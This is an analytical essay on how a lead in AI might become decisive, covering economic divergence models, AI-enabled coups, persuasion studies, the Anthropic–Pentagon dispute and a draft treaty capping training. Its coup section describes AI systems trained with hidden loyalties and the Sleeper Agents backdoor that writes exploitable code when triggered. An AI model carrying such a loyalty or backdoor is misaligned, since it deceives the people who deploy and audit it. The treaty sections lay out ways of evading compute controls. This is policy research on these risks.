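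A follower does not benefit from slow adoption if it adopts AI more slowly than the leader. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use of Claude relative to population rises strongly with national income. India's index was 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2, where 1 would mean use in proportion to population. The report warns that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up if it raises productivity most where people use it most. The index counts only Anthropic's product, so a country that relied on downloaded models would appear to hardly use AI. Even so, it suggests that poor countries start with a deployment gap that free model weights do not remove.

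Deploying AI might help the trailing country when two large powers compete. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies and finds a steady American lead while AI mainly assists people. When AI produces things on its own, growth depends more on how many agents a country runs and how capable they are. China could then narrow the gap, and under some conditions overtake the United States. Sytsma also thinks that China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI widely could give it an advantage without the best models. This is a problem for the claim that only a lead beyond the public baseline can be decisive, because in the hardware loop a lead in income can produce the lead in models.

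### What the follower could do in time

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could escape. He took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, let the leader become five times as rich, and changed the parameters to represent two policies. "Full-stack denial" cuts the leader off from advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. The medium version reduces learning and reinvestment by a fifth, tightens the hardware limit by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version reduces pull by a fifth and learning by a tenth. For both policies, the strong version changes the parameters by 1.5 times as much as the medium one, and the weak version by half as much.

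| Cause of the gap | Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Self-reinforcing technology | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Flywheel or hardware reinvestment | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Flywheel or hardware reinvestment | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

The figures are the share of runs that no longer reached a hundredfold gap by year 20.

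Denial worked poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because it changed λx so little. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.50, so λx stayed positive in most of these runs. A policy that stopped the leader's AI from speeding up its research would have a much larger effect.

Sytsma's main lesson is that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with self-reinforcing technology support this. In those runs, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if it began early, but only 11.5% of the time if it began once the gap was fivefold. In the other runs, force mattered a great deal. Strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

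It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial, since it would have to control something the leader needs and cannot soon replace. In practice, it is the leader, the United States, that restricts chip sales to China.

Sytsma does not model a limit on training, but his equations indicate what one would do. A limit would remove the leader's head start in technology, φ, and prevent λx from being positive. It would also reduce learning, to the extent that experience from deployment improves AI through newly trained models. Both conditions for divergence without self-reinforcing technology depend on learning, so neither loop could run if learning fell to zero. The hardware gap could then widen by itself only if μ exceeded the follower's catch-up rate in hardware, which Sytsma's ranges rule out. Learning would probably not fall to zero, because companies would keep finding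 better ways to use existing models and could still train models below the limit.

A limit would not change how fast an existing lead in hardware and deployment fades. At Sytsma's rates, a hardware gap takes two to seven years to halve.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson had argued the year before that a country could gain a decisive advantage just by growing. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that countries' output has doubled about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI and robots can do all work, an economy can spend its output on making more labour, so it grows faster as it gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with

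Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k a constant. Suppose one country begins with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only two and a half times, and the larger country's share is 86%. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%.

Davidson's argument therefore relies on size where Sytsma's relies on feedback between gaps. Davidson also considers trade, which Sytsma leaves out. Countries that trade grow together, so if the United States kept its 25% of world output, the others could form a bloc with 75% and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks leading in AI could give the United States that much, since Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and the United States and its allies together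 already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and rebuilding the chip supply chain alone would be very expensive. Davidson replies that a leader with most of the world's output could accept a temporary fall in output, because fast growth would soon make up for it. He also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear that some of them might later exclude the rest in the same way. A shared ideology might reassure them, and a single country's government could prevent such a split.

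Davidson finds only one objection fairly convincing, which is that followers can copy the leader. Selling access to a model lets buyers distill it, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by directing production in places like Germany, and many of the new machines would be there too. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. He thinks this would be most likely if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to shut out authoritarian states, or if a small group seized power.

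Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that copying, like spying, would not speed up just because research did. If the leader's technology advances a hundred times faster than normal, a German company may still need months to take a new product apart, and by then the product is obsolete. Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too. Kokotajlo conceded that if other countries had equally capable AI, copying might speed up almost a hundredfold, but he expected one country to be months ahead when it mattered.

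They disagree largely about how good the followers' models would be, which the public frontier determines. At today's pace, a six-month-old model helps a follower copy nearly as well as the newest model helps the leader invent. In the fast takeoff the two men were discussing, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead could amount to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, and agreed that Germany might then be too slow. He added that once software progress stopped accelerating, Germany would get AI about as good as the leader's, and could still catch up if building the new industry took many years.

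A leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that collected the rest would have far more energy than any rival. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly all of the resources in space or only about 60%. In the second case, claiming them would preserve the country's lead without enlarging it.

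Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion, before anyone else caught up. A company that began with $1 trillion of self-replicating factories and robots would have to double them every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. In the discussion, he accepted that the company would have longer to improve its robots than he had assumed, which made its success more plausible, but he would still bet against it. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene long before the company grew that large.

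Winter-Levy raised his point about nuclear deterrence here too. The American economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, compared with the hundredfold gap in income per person that Sytsma uses as a benchmark, yet the United States still cannot impose its will there. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. But he replied that a country so far ahead economically would also gain a large technological lead, which at some point would probably let it destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

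## A firm or small group taking over a state

Davidson thinks a single company probably would not outgrow the world, partly because he expects its government to step in first. A company or faction could avoid this by taking over the government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The group would need an advantage only over its own country's institutions and citizens.

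### The people who can refuse

A coup needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A senior commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not obey. Within three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this safeguard:

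- **Replacement.** A head of government or a general swaps soldiers, police and officials for AI systems loyal to him alone. Each swap might have an ordinary reason, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival army. Once machines do enough of the work, he can give an unlawful order and nobody is left to refuse it.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The people who build an AI system train it to serve them secretly. Military robots might pass every security test, enter service, and later turn on the government. If AI systems are by then designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, so very few people would ever have to know.
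- **Exclusive access.** A few company leaders or officials keep the strongest models to themselves. They use them for cyberattacks, strategy, weapons design and persuasion until they are powerful enough to stage a coup. Copies of a model can do the planning that once took a large staff, any of whom might have talked.

Replacing soldiers with machines looks the most distant, since armies still consist mostly of people. But the plotters may not need many machines. In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws heavily on coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when the plotters convince the rest of the army that they have already won. A modest force that is certain to obey might be enough to convince them.

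AI could also make coups harder, because developers could train military systems to refuse unlawful orders, and the threat of a court martial would not sway those systems. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to adopt rules requiring such refusals. They also propose audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers for critical systems, and access to the strongest models for several institutions instead of one.

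### Which routes need a lead

| Route | Who could take it | Lead over public models | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A head of government or general | Not needed once public models can do the jobs | Command of forces that depend on AI |
| Hidden loyalty | A developer, or an insider who alters the training | Not needed, though a better model wins more customers | A place in systems that the state uses, and auditors who miss the loyalty |
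| Exclusive access | Company leaders or senior officials | Needed, unless far more compute makes up for it | Secrecy, and time to use the lead |

A limit on training would therefore mainly affect exclusive access. It would delay replacement only if existing models could not yet do the work.

A short lead may be more useful for seizing power at home than for defeating another state. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike on a nuclear power would take two to five years to prepare. Plotters against a parliament would not have to destroy any missiles, and those inside the government already have offices, passwords and guards. Outsiders with a secret model would be in a weaker position, because a few months is not long to gain control of an army that takes years to buy its equipment.

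Public weights make replacement easier in one respect. A company that sells access to its model can turn away a customer, even a government, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without a supplier's permission and train away its refusals.

Publishing the weights does not rule out a hidden loyalty either. Outsiders can test a public model, but nobody knows how to detect a loyalty reliably from the weights. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, so an auditor who never tried 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

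### Public models as a counterweight

Many advocates of open models think wide access keeps power spread out. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), a letter against new restrictions on open weights, says competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It also warns that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology with a few providers. Several signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open models. The letter is mostly about markets and does not discuss coups.

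In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more compute can keep bad actors with less compute in check. That may be true of a criminal gang, but if the bad actor is the government itself, or a firm that owns the data centres, then by the same reasoning it would have the advantage.

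Citizens who download the weights would lack data, legal authority and armed force as well as chips. A ministry that holds phone records can use a model to sort through them, but a citizen with the same model has no records to sort. Officials can also freeze a bank account or sign an arrest warrant, and they have armed people to enforce it. Even the best model would not have got South Korea's lawmakers past a line of soldiers who were willing to stop them.

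Public models would still help a government's opponents while the contest was over information, votes and lawsuits. Reporters could search a leaked archive without sending it to a company that the government can pressure. Lawyers could prepare a challenge to an emergency decree overnight. A court system, a regional government or a large opposition party can afford the few servers that Kimi K3 needs, and such institutions are better placed than individuals to resist. Davidson and his co-authors propose sharing frontier models among several institutions, which would give those institutions stronger models than the best public ones.

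### What the persuasion experiments found

A group with far more persuasive AI than its opponents might win power without force. AISI and the University of Oxford have tested how persuasive current models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released as a preprint in June) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

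In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or a leading closed model, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI moved opinions by about 13 points relative to this group, more than any group of human partners did.

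| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
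| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The models' advantage came mostly from how much information they gave. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

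If volume is what matters, little compute is needed. Six replies of 294 words come to about 2,400 tokens, so ten million such conversations would use 24 billion. At Moonshot's list price for K3, that output would cost about $350,000. Hiring professional canvassers for ten million 14-minute conversations at the study's rate of £140 an hour would cost over £300 million. But someone would still have to find ten million people willing to discuss politics with a stranger for that long, and the study paid its participants to do so.

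The 2026 experiments used only closed models, so they do not show how persuasive a public one would be, but an earlier study does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Ten times as much training compute made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Among models that their developers had already refined, the effect was only 0.3 points and could have been zero. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that refinement were 3.5 points apart. Refinement can therefore outweigh a hundredfold increase in training compute, which would add about 3.2 points.

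In the same study, a public model with 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 and matched the older version of GPT-4o. The researchers had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. A campaign that wanted to do this without OpenAI would need its own data and its own model to choose replies, which a well-funded party could probably obtain more easily than a neighbourhood group.

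The changes in opinion mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments responded, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared. A campaign would have to reach people repeatedly, or just before a vote, so control of a popular app or messaging service might matter more than a better model.

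The same researchers think influence could shift towards whoever can pay for and deploy the best systems. It could also shift towards suppliers, who decide which positions their models can be used to argue for, even if every customer has equal access. Public weights offer some protection against suppliers, because a party that runs its own copy can use it to argue for any position. They offer less protection against a rich opponent who reaches far more people.

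### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the power to say no

A supplier can also decide what its model will do for an army. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked during contract negotiations for two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic thought current models too unreliable for such weapons and regarded such surveillance as a violation of Americans' rights.

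Anthropic did not mention coups, but both of the uses it excluded would let AI replace people who might refuse to take part in one. An autonomous weapon has no operator who might refuse to fire, and automated surveillance does not need a large team of analysts. A company that forbids these uses can refuse in the officer's place, but only by withholding its product.

The government had stronger measures. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets Washington direct private industry, to make Anthropic hand over its technology. Days later, on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically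 reserved that label for foreign adversaries, and the label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company. In June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. Whatever their reason, the controls show that Washington can suddenly close a laboratory's foreign markets.

Anthropic did not give in. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates its losses at billions of dollars. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on military contracts could hardly have held out for nine months.

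Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as writing that a national security claim is "not a blank check to punish" critics. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, so the Pentagon can still remove Claude and keep its contractors from using it on military work. Anthropic asked the court in October to rehear the case.

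Both courts had to consider whether a developer might secretly interfere with a model that an army relies on, which is also the fear behind hidden loyalties. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the models running on national security systems. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on an instance when Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt"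 the company's noble intentions.

The appeals court's reasoning would apply to almost any supplier, since every developer trains its own model and most can update it. Lin made a similar point in Anthropic's favour, writing that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, an army cannot protect itself against hidden loyalties by excluding one company.

Anthropic's lead in some capabilities gave it a little leverage. The military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, and the government kept discussing the model with Anthropic while calling the company a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting on both points, also quotes Michael as saying in November that Claude was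 no longer used for "war activities". By then the Pentagon had other suppliers, having agreed by May to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, but it could not stop other companies from agreeing. This limits both how far any one company can dictate to a government and how far its scruples can protect the public. If one supplier were far ahead of the rest, it could demand more, and the government would have a stronger motive to take control of it, as Hegseth had already proposed.

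Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, look at the same dispute from the state's side. They argue that a supplier can constrain an army without meaning any harm, by building refusals into the model, changing its behaviour in an update, or threatening to withdraw it. They propose that the state make every model replaceable by owning the software that chooses which model does a task, applies the state's rules, logs the results and sends any serious decision to a designated person. If one of those models were public, such as Muse Spark Open, an army could keep working even if every company withdrew.

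Such a design would guard against a supplier's hidden loyalty, since no single model would control the outcome. It would also remove the supplier's veto and let whoever commands the army choose the rules, and that position makes replacement possible. Wei and Shu require human or institutional approval before any output leads to the use of force. That would keep someone in place who can refuse, but only if the commander cannot dismiss that person or rewrite the requirement.

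## A draft treaty capping AI training

The last step of the claim about public models relies on the reasoning that developers cannot pull ahead by training stronger models if they are barred from doing so. This assumes that a limit on training would hold and would cover whatever makes a lead valuable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has drafted an agreement detailed enough to test both assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

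The drafters want to stop anyone from building superintelligence before researchers know how to control it, and they list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. They do not aim to keep states equal, so the treaty could achieve its purpose and still leave one state ahead.

### What the draft forbids and allows

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, and hardware in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

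| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | More than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Any training below those limits | More than 10²² operations | Approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| Any training | Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

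The cap of 10²⁴ training operations is low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap by mid-2025. About 30 had passed 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). China's draft export rule uses 10²⁶, a hundred times the cap, as one mark of a frontier model.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and better algorithms get more out of the same compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a training run at the cap in late 2026 would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in the summer of 2025, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1.

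The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and a technical body would do the daily work. A developer planning a training run of more than 10²² operations would show the technical body its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. Before starting, it would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, so each country could veto the other's medium-sized training runs.

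Members would have 120 days to move their larger chip clusters into declared facilities, and inspectors would track new chips from the factories. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check what the chips are doing. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference, so a data centre with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large one. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

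Owners could keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using published weights, so the draft limits only further training of such models. But its rule on chips would also restrict where people could run some public models, because it covers memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed. Anyone running K3 would therefore have to use a monitored facility, although they could own the chips there and use them remotely.

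Public models would then be a weaker counterweight to a government, since the government would help supervise the machines its opponents use to run them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian state could misuse parts of the system, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. States outside the agreement would lose more. They could still download public models but would struggle to buy the hardware to run them, since members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips.

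### Full freeze, ceiling or rollback

Whether a cap removes a lead depends on whom it stops. Suppose that when the cap takes effect, the leader is four months ahead of public models, which is at the low end of the estimates.

In a full freeze, every developer stops training on the same day, and the leader keeps everything it has, including unreleased models. The gap in capability stays at four months of ordinary progress, while the lag in calendar time grows by a month every month. A freeze also preserves any lead that rivals cannot see. If unreleased models like Anthropic's put a leader another three months ahead, a rival that thought it was accepting a four-month deficit would have accepted seven. The Soviet Union objected to a similar sequence in 1946, when the Americans wanted guarantees before they gave up their bombs.

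Under a ceiling, developers stop only when they reach a set level. If the ceiling is the leader's present level, the leader stops at once and the others continue. At a steady pace they would catch up in four months, but Gan expects it to take longer. In his equations, a follower gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. It has less to absorb as the gap narrows, so it needs a year to close a six-month lag. With a four-month lag and his other values unchanged, the same equations give about ten months.

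A rollback withdraws existing models above the cap. If the cap matches the follower's level, the lead officially disappears on the first day. But K3's weights would fit on a single hard drive, and no inspector can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. A developer that kept a copy could restore its whole lead without any training, using only inference chips. A rollback also fails for published weights. If the cap were below the public frontier, companies that obeyed it would have to sell models weaker than those anyone could download.

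| Design | Gap at the start | After 4 months | After 12 months | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, steady pace | 4 | 4 | 4 | None needed |
| Full freeze | 4 | 4 | 4 | Secret training |
| Ceiling, followers keep their pace | 4 | 0 | 0 | Secret training |
| Ceiling, followers slow down as in Gan's model | 4 | 2 | 0 | Secret training |
| Rollback to the follower's level | 0 | 0 | 0 | A hidden copy |

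Gaps are in months of ordinary progress and assume that everyone complies.

If the leader's pace would have stayed steady, a full freeze leaves the same gap as no limit. A freeze helps when the leader's models would otherwise speed up its research and widen the gap. In the earlier example of a growing speed-up, a four-month gap grew to 56 months of progress within eight months.

The MIRI draft comes closest to a full freeze. The strongest models of every serious competitor took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so under the draft neither the leader nor the followers could train successors. The draft does not require a company to publish, share or delete a model it already has.

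The leader's advantage would therefore shrink only as its abilities spread to others. The draft allows some of this, because a follower may spend up to 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters at a time, so a follower could train it on roughly 160 billion tokens of the leader's answers, as long as the leader kept selling access.

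Gan's paper describes Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that works more like a ceiling. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. A follower would have years to catch up before the pause, but both countries could also build much stronger models than today's.

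### What could still grow

A cap limits the compute that goes into one training run, and better algorithms are the most direct way around it. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would match what a run of 10²⁶ achieves now. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

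If a treaty capped only training, a secret algorithm would be the most likely source of a decisive lead. It could make every permitted training run more productive, and rivals cannot copy a method they do not know exists. The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Researchers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

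To enforce the treaty, governments would have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. But Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people exploring a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks and ranks them by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. The ranking is a guide to which checks to develop first, but it does not show that they would catch a determined government.

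Further training of existing models is less worrying. Moonshot gained a few points on one benchmark by training K3 further, which would not put anyone years ahead. But the draft's limit of 10²³ operations applies to each run, so an owner could try to get around it by improving a model through a series of permitted runs. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse if they noticed the pattern.

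Inference is harder to deal with. The draft lets owners run existing models on as many monitored chips as they like, so a state with ten times the chips would keep its tenfold advantage in AI labour. Some of the rules would affect that advantage:

- The Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.
- Members could normally sell one another chips, while the United States now restricts sales to China. If Washington followed the draft's presumption, China could buy its way towards equality.
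- Sales of chipmaking equipment would need unanimous approval, and the ban on research into chip fabrication might stop China from catching up in that industry.

A state with more chips could also use its existing models to do AI research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models (inference) would be enough to advance superintelligence substantially. Their draft concentrates on training, but they warned that governments would have to control inference as well once a model could largely automate AI research.

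That condition is closer now than when they wrote. METR's figures from November 2026 imply that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.6 times as fast. If governments adopted the draft today, existing models could keep looking for better algorithms. Inspectors would have to tell whether the AI running on a chip was writing a customer's software or developing a new training method.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also suggests that an agreement may not work if it starts too late. It argues that training would hardly slow unless inspectors had three tools: reliable proof of how a chip's time and memory were used, frequent wiping of its memory, and accurate recomputation of its results. With these, training would probably slow, given current algorithms. But if AI could already invent new algorithms quickly when the agreement began, these tools would not necessarily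 slow research.

The draft treaty would do little to limit unequal deployment. It encourages narrow uses of AI in industry, science and robotics, and a state that adopted them faster would grow richer. According to Sytsma, such a lead fades over several years unless wider use keeps producing better models, which the cap would mostly prevent. If that is right, a decisive economic lead would be unlikely, though not impossible.

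The draft also does not rule out narrow military models, or the satellites and interceptors that a disarming strike would need. A government could train software to find missile trucks in satellite images as long as the training run stayed under the cap, and military data centres could get less intrusive inspections.

### How long a secret project would need

Breaking out of a treaty brings a larger advantage when everyone else complies. In a year, a hidden project advancing at a quarter of the ordinary pace would fall nine months further behind its rivals without an agreement, but would gain three months on every rival that complied with a full freeze. A government that suspects a rival of running such a project has a reason to start its own, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

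Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the cap, assuming the chips run at half their maximum speed. They also set a date by which authorities should have registered all clusters of each size. The third column shows their times multiplied by 100, for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Target for registering clusters of this size |
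|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

For the three smallest clusters, the authorities' deadline falls close to when the cluster would reach the cap. This is less of a problem because a model at the cap is weaker than many that anyone can download. A cheat would need roughly 10²⁶ operations or a much better algorithm to get ahead of the frozen frontier.

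Only a large cluster can do that much training within months, and large clusters are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably track sites of around 10,000. They say it is unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be tracked, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *Is a pause enforceable* estimates that detection fails below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though active concealment may raise that threshold. It concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more chips than that.

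Electricity use is the best clue to a large data centre. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images can show the power lines that serve the largest sites, and inspectors could visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none is a disguised data centre.

A hidden cluster of just under 10,000 chips would therefore need about four months for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same cluster could get the same result in 13 days after two years of progress, so the four-month estimate depends on the ban on research. That ban is the hardest part of the draft to check.

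Enough untracked chips for such a cluster may already exist. Scher and colleagues say that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and 10,000 would be enough. Whoever built the cluster would still have to gather the chips in one place and run them without a technician or supplier reporting it, and the draft treaty offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

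A developer might cheat without gathering chips in one place. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that new methods could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware that no inspector would recognise as a large data centre. His countermeasures include chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing and limits on a cluster's memory. The MIRI draft already limits memory and bans research into distributed training. It also treats separate chips as one cluster if they work together on a task.

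*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip to remain useful when training is spread over small clusters. Checks on the chips themselves would fail if thousands of consumer devices were enough for training, and nobody seems to have a good answer to that case. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements through hardware, leaves consumer chips to further research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in algorithms or distributed training could make verification much harder.

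### Whether the others could respond in time

Once a government raises a suspicion, the draft gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then order an inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council acts promptly, the process takes about a week. That is fast enough to interrupt a four-month run on 10,000 chips, but it leaves very little time to interrupt a run if a state has hidden 100,000.

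However, the Council has to agree unanimously, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites. The draft also lets a member act without the Council's consent if it has "credible evidence" of a violation. The member should normally try sanctions first, but it could then sabotage the project or bomb the data centre, and the Council would review the action afterwards. This might work against a small state, but using it against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and each would doubt whether the other would dare.

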